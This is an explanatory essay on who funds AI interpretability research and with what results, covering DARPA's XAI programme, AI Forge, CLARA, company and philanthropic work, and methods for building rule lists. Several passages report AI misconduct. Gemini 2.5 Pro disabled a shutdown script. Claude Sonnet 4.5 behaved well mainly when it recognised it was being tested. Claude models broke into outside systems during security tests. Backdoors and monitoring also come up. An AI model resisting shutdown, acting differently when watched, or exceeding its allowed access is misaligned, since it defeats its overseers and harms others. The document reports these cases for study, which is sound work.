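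The history of neural networks is also only one case, and Hooker chose it knowing how it ended. Other ideas that failed on the machines of the 1990s may simply have been poor ones, and people rarely write histories of those. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks show that a very good method can go unrecognized because of neglect, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

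## What have governments funded, and what came of it?

Public agencies can fund methods that companies neglect. The best-known attempt to do this for transparency is the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Rudin argues that DARPA simply assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If so, the agency may have paid researchers to explain black boxes that nobody needed.

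### A chart without data

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for proposals, attributed the difficulty of understanding AI systems to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with rules that people could more or less read, and they could explain themselves by printing out their steps. But they were too expensive to build and broke down in messy situations. Programs that learned from data worked better but were harder to follow. DARPA concluded that accuracy and explainability are in "inherent tension".

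Gunning, the programme's first manager, illustrated this tension in a chart for prospective applicants. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) plots prediction accuracy against explainability for deep learning, decision trees and more than ten other methods. Deep learning is shown as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. The chart is labelled "notional", its axes have no units, and the positions are not based on a dataset.

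Rudin reprinted the chart to criticize it. A drawing like this can't show how large the trade-off is, or whether it is the same for loan records as for photographs. The leaderboard results described earlier suggest that, on tabular data, the best interpretable models performed only slightly worse than the black boxes of the time.

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which affected what it asked for. It wanted to give future developers a range of options, so that those who needed accuracy could choose a more explainable neural network and those who needed clarity could choose a more accurate interpretable model. This plan is sensible if the trade-off is real, but where an interpretable model is just as accurate, developers have no reason to start with a neural network.

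### Three strategies and two test problems

One of the three strategies DARPA suggested was building interpretable models. Its first example was Bayesian rule lists, a method Rudin had helped develop for learning short lists of if-then rules. So the call offered money for the kind of work Rudin wanted. But DARPA justified funding such models "even if their performance is less than optimal", which accepts a trade-off between interpretability and performance that Rudin disputes.

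Under "deep explanation", researchers would change neural networks so that the networks learned features people could recognise, or produced explanations along with their answers. One suggestion was to train a second network to write a sentence justifying the first network's classification. Under "model induction", researchers would instead treat the original model as a black box, vary its inputs, watch its outputs and fit a simpler model that roughly imitated it.

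Model induction is another name for post-hoc explanation. Deep explanation includes both partly interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. For example, a network designed to compare parts of a bird with known examples is partly interpretable, but a sentence that a second network writes to explain the first is a post-hoc explanation and may misdescribe what the first network did.

The test problems also favoured neural networks. In one, an intelligence analyst had to pick out items of interest from a large collection of multimedia data, such as video of two trucks being loaded. In the other, an operator had to decide which missions to give a simulated autonomous vehicle, such as a drone. Gunning told applicants that they could include structured data, but only in addition to images and video. The Pentagon had good reasons for these choices, since its analysts watch a lot of video, but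 the choices meant that the programme would produce little evidence about claim (a), which is mainly about tables of data about borrowers or defendants.

The call also excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice", which probably mattered. Such exclusions are normal for agencies like DARPA, which exist to take risks. But much of what Rudin says interpretable models lack is evolutionary: faster searches for good rule lists, better interfaces, and software that doesn't need an expert. A team that proposed to spend four years on that work might well have been ineligible.

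### The money

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, five of the eleven teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both.

The programme had its own line in the Pentagon's budget. The 2017 figure below is from the document DARPA sent to Congress in February 2018, and the others are from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019).

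| Fiscal year | Budget for the XAI programme |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million |
| 2018 | $17.4 million |
| 2019 | $18.8 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million |

These add up to about $73 million, excluding any money for 2021 and assuming Congress granted the 2020 request in full. Inside Defense reported that DARPA requested $409 million for AI research and development in 2020, so the XAI programme was about 6% of the total. Even if DARPA had spent all of the XAI money on interpretable models, the balance of its AI research would have changed only slightly.

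Gunning had told applicants to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year per team. Charles River Analytics, a company near Boston, got close to $8 million over four years, near the top of that range. It had three partners on the project, including the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose share was $1.4 million according to The Robot Report. A team of eight computer scientists at Oregon State University received $7.1 million.

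The budget documents do not show how much money was allotted to each of the three strategies. DARPA planned to have one early prototype for each in 2018, which suggests that it meant to support all three, though not necessarily equally.

Project titles can mislead anyone who tries to work out the shares. Charles River called its project "Causal Models to Explain Learning", and the call had listed causal models as an example of interpretable models. But this project's causal models described other systems, including deep neural networks, so its explanations were still explanations of black boxes. The team looked inside a network for concepts that people use, such as an object in a scene. It then added or removed a concept and recorded how the network's output changed. It used the results to build a causal model of the network, which software turned into a story for the user. This is careful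 work, and the experiments make it better than guessing from correlations.

Other teams produced heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced a decision, methods for finding what individual units in a network respond to, and ways to choose training examples that teach users how a model behaves. Some worked on probabilistic models designed to be easier to reason about. Judging by these projects, more of the money probably went to explaining neural networks than to replacing them, though nobody has published a breakdown of the spending.

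### What 12,700 people showed

DARPA insisted on testing explanations on people. In the first-round design described by Gunning and Aha, some users did a task with an ordinary system that couldn't give explanations, while others used the new system with full, partial or no explanations. Comparing the groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of a different model.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Gunning's successor, Turek, reports about 12,700 participants across the whole programme. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video. The other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

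People preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is weak evidence in favour of explanations, because people may also like explanations that mislead them. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. They helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Explanations that took a lot of mental effort could make users do worse.

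These effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI system gives an analyst 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and the analyst normally accepts them all. With explanations, the analyst spots four of the ten mistakes, and 94 of the final decisions are right. But if the explanations are so tiring that the analyst also rejects five good recommendations, the number falls to 89, one fewer than without explanations. If the system were right 98 times out of 100, explanations could add at most two correct decisions. So the value of an explanation partly depends on how often the model fails, and a funder can't assume that a method that helped with one model will help with a better one.

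Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* reports that participants found flaws in an AI system's reasoning using the university team's new tools, and found many more once the researchers told them to use the tools in a structured way. Alan Fern, who led the team, said this surprised them a bit. Explanations may be much less useful to people who haven't been trained to use them.

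A study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare is harder to interpret. Software that detects collapsed lungs explained its decisions by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples apparently taught them how the software behaved, which is what an explanation should do, but predicting the software's answer does not show that patients would get better diagnoses.

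The clearest success for post-hoc methods came from Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can plant a "backdoor", which makes the model err whenever a certain pattern appears in an image. The Carnegie Mellon tool generated images of possible patterns, which the user then tested on the model. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the available automated detectors. Rudin's argument for simpler models is hard to apply to cases like this, where the user may have received a finished image classifier from a supplier and had no say in how it was built.

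Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let people give a self-driving system advice in the form of written rules. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised users' trust much more than explanations alone did. It makes sense that users trust a system more when they can correct it. Interpretable models have a similar appeal, because people who can read a model's rules can often change them.

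### Accuracy gains from explanation

The programme also produced some evidence against its own chart. Guided Zoom, another Berkeley technique, used explanation methods to improve an image classifier. When an ordinary network classifies a bird, an explanation method can show which parts of the photograph it relied on. Guided Zoom compares this evidence with the evidence the network relied on for each species during training. If the network has picked one species while looking at the wrong part of the bird, the comparison can change the answer. Turek gives these results for one standard network:

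| Photographs of | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Dogs | 86.9% correct | 88.3% correct |
| Aircraft | 87.5% correct | 88.9% correct |

The technique removed about 15% of the mistakes on birds and about 11% on dogs and aircraft, though the gains look small. All three tasks involve telling apart things that look very similar, where checking the evidence should help most.

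So work on explanation can raise accuracy, and the people who ran the programme came to think that the tension between accuracy and explainability was less strict than they had assumed. This result gives Rudin some support, but less than it seems to, because Guided Zoom makes a black box more accurate without making it readable. It shows that studying a network can be worth the effort, but it does not show whether a model that people can follow would have done as well.

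The original plan could have tested the chart properly by measuring both axes, at least for images and drones. In the second phase, all the teams were supposed to work on common problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory, which would also measure existing methods for comparison. But the organisers decided that it was more valuable to let teams explore a variety of problems, so the laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably improved the studies, and variety has its own value in a young field, but it left DARPA without a direct comparison of its three strategies after four years and more than $47 million. Turek's 2021 presentation still included the trade-off chart, which was still marked "notional".

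### The theory that didn't arrive

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. It had three tasks: summarise what psychologists know about explanation, turn that knowledge into a computational model, and check the model's predictions against the other teams' results. With a working model, developers could have estimated how well an explanation would work before recruiting people to test it.

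The team completed the summary but had to give up on the computational model. As late as March 2019, DARPA's budget plans for the following year included showing that the model was getting better at predicting how explanations perform. The team instead produced a descriptive model, a diagram of the steps by which an explanation might help. In the diagram, an explanation changes the user's picture of how the system works, which changes how well the user does the task and how far they trust the system. Researchers can measure each step separately, and the other teams used the diagram to design their studies. But it does not predict how large any of the effects will be, so developers still have to test explanations on people, which is slow and expensive.

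The last product was software, which DARPA had required the teams to deliver. Their code, papers and reports went into a public collection called XAITK. The collection partly addresses Rudin's complaint about toolkits, but it mostly helps people who already have a black-box model.

### Did DARPA favour explaining black boxes?

The evidence supports Rudin on the assumption behind the programme. DARPA stated the trade-off as a fact, illustrated it without data and dropped the comparison that might have tested it. It also chose problems on which interpretable models were unlikely to do well. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose the name "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to reflect its aim of making AI understandable through effective explanations. On claim (b), the programme probably added to the imbalance.

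The case that the money was badly spent is weaker, because the Pentagon wanted to use neural networks on video and in drones, and no rule list can do those jobs. A better criticism is that DARPA took a pattern that may hold for its own problems and presented it as true of machine learning in general, in a chart that researchers who work on lending or medicine also read.

DARPA also paid for user studies, which were rare among the conference papers in the audit described earlier. Supporters of interpretable models also need this kind of evidence, because even a short list of rules doesn't help a judge who misreads it.

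The programme came too early to provide much evidence about claim (c), since the frontier models of 2026 did not yet exist. It did fund some research on understanding neural networks, which people who make claim (c) now want funded on a larger scale.

### AI Forge

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set) and robustness against deliberate attack. The result is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing and standards. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 guide for applicants, justifies public funding on grounds close to claim (c). It says that some problems matter for national security but offer companies no quick profit, which leaves them "underfunded and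 under-explored".

University-led teams will do the research. The guide sets no budget and names no recipients, so it is too early to compare the size of AI Forge with that of the XAI programme. The guide does promise access to frontier models and the computing power to study them, which may be more useful to academics than a grant because they rarely have many GPUs.

DARPA's aims have changed since 2016. It now considers many interpretability methods too weak because they show only that a feature "mattered". It wants methods that identify which internal mechanism causes a decision and predict what that mechanism will do under stress. The experiment that swapped Claude's Texas features for California ones was a small test of this kind. DARPA wants such tests to be reliable enough for operators to use in real missions.

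Another challenge concerns AI agents that fail only after a long series of steps. The cause may be a small event much earlier, and researchers have to find it without access to the model's internals. This restriction is realistic because a government that buys a system from a company may get a model that is secret as well as complicated.

DARPA also wants to automate interpretability, because experts can't examine every model by hand. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. Some of the letters to German loan applicants had this fault. The two remaining challenges are to trace how an agent forms goals and plans, and to check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds that of human experts. The last challenge is mostly about evaluating results, so some of its funding may not belong in a total of interpretability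 spending.

None of the five challenges involves building models that people could follow from the start. AI Forge therefore addresses claim (c), and it worsens the imbalance in claim (b) if mechanistic work counts as explaining black boxes. The omission may partly reflect who helped choose the challenges. DARPA drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and companies that sell large neural networks are unlikely to propose replacing them. But nobody has a readable model that can do what a frontier model does, so DARPA had little choice in a programme about frontier models.

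### CLARA

A smaller DARPA programme from 2026, CLARA, comes closer to what Rudin asked for. It pays researchers to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions from explicit logical rules. Granted AI, a website about research grants, quotes DARPA's aim as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on logical proofs and building blocks of logic that people have checked. In such a system, a neural network might identify the vehicles in a photograph, while written rules decide whether to raise an alarm. A person could check every step in applying the rules, but not every step in identifying the vehicles.

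Some CLARA teams will develop such combinations, and others will put the tools into a common software library. Universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses could apply, with proposals due in April 2026. The teams must release their software under a licence that lets others reuse it freely, which addresses the shortage of good software for transparent methods more directly than a published paper would.

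CLARA mainly addresses claim (b), because it pays for systems with understandable parts built in. It could also help with claim (a) if the tools suit ordinary decisions such as lending. But a team can receive only up to $2 million, about a quarter of what Charles River received to explain black boxes. If lock-in holds interpretable methods back, awards of this size may produce good prototypes without making the methods cheap enough for companies to adopt.

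### Britain and the rest of Europe

European governments also fund transparency research. For example, German and EU money supported the paper on explanation methods mentioned at the start. The paper falls on the side of claim (b) that critics think already gets enough. Funding acknowledgements in papers like this one list the funder but not the amount, so they are a poor guide to how much Europe spends.

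In 2026, Britain gave £60 million of public money to two laboratories that are looking for alternatives to today's AI architectures. The funding is a response to lock-in, and it is large for this field, about as much as DARPA budgeted for the XAI programme from 2017 to 2020. But it does not directly address any of the three claims, because a new architecture could be cheaper or more reliable than a transformer and just as hard to understand. It would help with claim (c) only if the laboratories made understandability one of their goals for a better architecture.

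## What do AI companies and philanthropies fund, and what came of it?

AI companies, their investors and a few philanthropies have paid for much of the research on what happens inside large neural networks. Their spending is harder to trace than DARPA's because companies rarely publish a budget for mechanistic interpretability.

The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that tens of millions of dollars went into it after a breakthrough in 2023. The total is probably higher, since two hundred researchers at $300,000 each would cost $60 million in a single year, excluding computing.

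### Who pays

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the best-known company interpretability teams, but neither team's cost is public. In late 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Those projects include security and monitoring, so the number doesn't measure how many people were moved to interpretability.

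Goodfire, the startup that raised $50 million in 2025, raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm B Capital. (The announcement appears in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline has the wrong amount.) The two rounds add up to almost three times DARPA's budget for the XAI programme. But Goodfire also has to develop a product with this money, and part of its research is on biology.

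In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026). There was no sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026). Anthropic already had a small stake in Goodfire from a $1 million investment in 2025.

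The takeover price suggests that AI companies will consider paying a lot for this kind of expertise once their own models cause problems, although it is not research spending.

In the conference dataset described earlier, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. The 120 papers cover every safety topic, and acknowledgements don't show grant sizes. Still, no other philanthropy in the data looks big enough to replace Open Philanthropy if it lost interest. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research, with model transparency among the themes, and planned to spend about $40 million.

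Many researchers combine several sources of money. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge funding from Coefficient Giving, two US government agencies, a Samsung grant, and a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that established Harvard's Kempner Institute. Companies later hire some researchers whom philanthropies support. Thomas Fel studied vision models at the Kempner Institute for two years and was leaving for Goodfire when he gave the interview in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*.

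### Google DeepMind's verdict on sparse autoencoders

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models whose measurable result should show progress on that problem.

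Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one of the main reasons. At any point in a language model's computation, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at that moment. Most f values are zero. Researchers judged an autoencoder by its error for a given number of active features.

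The team spent much of 2024 on this work and found designs with smaller errors. But a perfect copy of h was unrealistic, and nobody could tell what the tool could do with an imperfect one, or how much reducing the error helped.

Practical tasks were more informative. One involved probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can be used, for example, to flag harmful requests. An ordinary probe gives a weight to every number in that activity, while a sparse autoencoder probe uses only a few features that people can name. The team predicted that sparse autoencoder probes would cope better with requests unlike those in their training examples, because they would rely on meaningful concepts. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were similarly poor on "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

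Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but a set of labelled examples works better when researchers already know what they are looking for. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The team's view deserves some weight because specialists don't often say this about a method they have spent a year on.

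A small experiment at Anthropic, using features from a closely related tool, suggests one reason why feature maps can disappoint. When Claude answers a question about the colour of grass, two active features both seem to mean "green". Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect, apparently because that feature is about the numerical codes for colours in computer programs.

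Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a test with ten groups of three to five such lookalikes. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and its score was:

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect score is 0, and random guessing would average 0.5.

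| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, in the first two rows, Claude did only slightly better than chance. Ten groups is a very small sample, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. But someone who relied on these descriptions could easily attribute a model's behaviour to the wrong feature.

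AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods of steering language models, or pushing their output towards a chosen concept. According to Orgad and colleagues, prompting (typing an instruction) and fine-tuning (extra training on examples) often beat the interpretability methods. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning requires knowledge of the model's internals, so a company that only wants to change how its chatbot writes has little reason to pay for interpretability. AxBench is weaker evidence about whether interpretability helps find hidden faults, because a developer can't write an instruction to correct a fault that nobody has noticed.

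### A safety test that stopped working

Google DeepMind's team uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in 2025, as the example of what interpretability can do. The rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at telling when it was being tested, and it behaved well in tests.

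Anthropic's researchers fixed this with a steering vector. A common way to make one is to record the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts and take the difference:

v = average activity on prompts that look like tests − average activity on ordinary prompts

While the model runs, researchers subtract αv from its activity h to weaken whatever in the model represents being in a test, where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%. The fix was only partial, so 8% is not an exact rate for real use, but a release decision based on the original 0% would have relied on a flawed test.

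The method that worked was one of the simplest, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort that had gone into them. Nanda (2025) uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

A newer tool helped with the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in writing, and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activity. The tool showed signs that Claude was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated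 a deliberately misaligned model better with the tool than without it.

The descriptions may still be wrong, which is why the checks with other methods matter. The training rewards text from which the second copy can rebuild the numbers, but it doesn't directly reward text for being true or readable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critical blog post, warns that the tool could invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

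Some uses are unrelated to safety. Goodfire studied the company Prima Mente's model of chemical changes to DNA, and says that it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The claim comes from a fundraising announcement, and a marker is still far from a treatment. Orgad and colleagues mention a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They also report that research on how language models learn from examples in a prompt influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

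As the Mamba case shows, one grant sometimes helps researchers both understand models and make them more capable. This complicates claim (c), which treats the two goals as competing for the same money. Some safety researchers consider this overlap a drawback of interpretability, because they don't want to speed up AI development.

Developers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the maths problems and to accept being shut down. When they added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This took far less work than analysing the network's internals would have.

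### Anthropic changes course

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading what a model writes will catch fewer problems, and tools that read its internal activity will matter more.

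Another reason is that companies now have real incidents to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found none as serious.

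A search like this shows what a model did. But Claude's written output may not show whether it internally represented the systems as real, which affects how worrying the incidents are. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a question his team would naturally ask.

The two teams reached similar positions for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers emphasise that their earlier methods did poorly on practical tasks, while Lindsey stresses the growing need for practical help. Both teams still do basic research. Lindsey's team studies how models reason and generalise, and work on sparse autoencoders continues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, according to the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*.

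The change affects what extra money would buy, because a funder who wants a complete account of how a frontier model works can no longer assume that the two best-known company teams are mainly working towards one.

### Why so little of the research gets used

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks standards for judging whether research is useful more than it lacks methods. They call research "actionable" if it leads people to make a decision outside the field that they would not otherwise have made.

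Orgad and colleagues blame the incentives first. A conference can accept a paper because its method is new, without asking whether anyone could use it. Reviewers may dismiss a paper that applies an existing method to a real problem as "merely engineering". Rudin has a similar complaint about reviewers, but she wants more credit for simple models, while Orgad and colleagues want more credit for useful results.

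Success in interpretability research is also hard to recognise. An image classifier can be tested on a standard set of photographs to see how many it gets right, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Researchers therefore often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. A method for steering a model's behaviour could outperform every other method tested in its paper and still work less well than typing an instruction to the model.

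Many studies also use small models or examine only how a model predicts a single next word, while users ask for whole documents. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them as not actionable enough. That seems high for a workshop on this subject, though a single reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to count.

The last obstacle is access. Most methods need a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its internal activity, but the companies that make the most powerful models usually keep both secret. University researchers therefore study models that anyone can download, and can't check whether their results apply to the models that worry people most. A larger grant doesn't solve this unless a company also agrees to give researchers access.

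Orgad and colleagues want researchers to name the problem they hope to solve, say who could act on the result, and test their methods against prompting and fine-tuning. A funder could easily write these requirements into a call for proposals. The testing requirement is probably the most valuable, because it would show early on whether an expensive method beats these cheaper ones. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and don't think every project should meet this standard.

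### The case for basic research

The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, saying that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues that if every project has to beat simple methods on a practical task, the surviving projects will be those that did well on it, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. A method that is slightly worse at the task today but could eventually explain much more would lose its funding.

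Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should do it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they expect researchers to do too much of it even without encouragement, because many find it the most enjoyable kind of work. They advise exploring for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and then deliberately deciding whether to continue.

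Goodfire's work on neurons is the best recent example in favor of basic research. Besides the results on GPT-2 XL described earlier, Nick Cammarata did a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right, some of the money spent on those tools went towards a problem that was smaller than researchers thought. He had previously given up on the subject feeling pessimistic, and a funder who insisted on quick results might not have paid for a second attempt.

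Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees called the work historic, while specialists were more reserved. Mowshowitz thinks the work is an important advance but says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compares interpretability to thermodynamics, which explained steam engines long after people had begun using them. But he also warns, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), that Cammarata may be wrong about the result or what it means.

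Early practical tests of neurons have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in openly available models and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model. Tests using neurons also suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

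A discovery about how networks are organised led to some useful tools within weeks, but it did not make interpretability better than simpler methods at every task. This is a reasonable argument for continuing some long-term research, but neither this one success nor the history of neural networks can show how much of the budget that research should get.

### Does company money tilt the field?

Companies mostly pay for tools that help with their own opaque models. Anthropic's team monitors Claude and investigates its failures. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI, where they will watch training runs for unexpected behaviour. IT之家 reports that the findings will go mainly to OpenAI's research teams, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

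Terms like these affect what the public learns. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, made a separate agreement to place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

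The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders with no such agreement can't tell whether Goodfire's results on neurons hold for models with secret designs, though some of the results probably do.

Company money is only one reason the field concentrates on large opaque models. Coefficient Giving funds safety research because it worries about catastrophes from very powerful AI, and DARPA's AI Forge also studies frontier models. These funders would probably choose similar topics even if companies spent nothing. Companies also give some of their work away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, released their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models.

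For claim (c), the tilt is mostly good news, because companies are paying to understand the models they build. Whether it is a problem for claim (b) again depends on how mechanistic work is classified.

The effect on claim (a) is less direct. Banks are starting to use these tools too. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Banks need such a method for language models, because language models have no readable substitute. But if the same tools made regulators comfortable with opaque credit scores, banks would have less reason to build scores that borrowers can check. Investors would gain little from readable scores, for the reasons Rudin gives, and the largest philanthropy in this field is mainly worried about other risks.

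## Why are transparent models costly to build, and how has the cost fallen?

Companies and philanthropies mostly fund work on large networks, so university researchers have done most of the work on reducing the time it takes to build small, readable models. Building them takes computing time, because short models are hard to find, and it also takes subject experts' time. The computing time has fallen sharply since 2017, but the expert time has probably fallen much less.

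### Why a short model is hard to find

As in the example of the noisy loan records, the algorithms that Rudin describes look for the best combination of low error and small size. For a list of rules, the score to minimise is:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list with a 33% error scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A ten-rule list with a 31% error scores 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so the short list wins. The long list would win only if λ were below about 0.003.

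Scoring one rule list is quick, but there are a great many possible lists. Order matters because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered lists of three and about 9 billion of five, not counting the choice of what each rule predicts.

A neural network has far more numbers to set, but training can adjust all of them slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. A program can't adjust a rule list this way because each rule is either in the list or not.

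For decades, most programs, such as CART (1984), avoided the search by being greedy. They picked the best first question, then the best next one, and never went back. Rudin says greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1–2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets.

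Greedy methods can also make simple models look worse than they are. If a greedy tree does badly, nobody can tell whether the program missed a good short tree. A bank might then buy a black box it didn't need. A program that proves its tree is the best possible removes this doubt, though only for the training data and the conditions it had to choose from.

### How CORELS avoids trying every list

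CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules on rearrest, supplies such a proof. As Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, the algorithm starts with an empty list, adds one condition at a time and records the best score so far. Before extending a list, it calculates a lower bound, a score that no extension can beat. If the bound is no better than the best score so far, CORELS skips every extension of that list.

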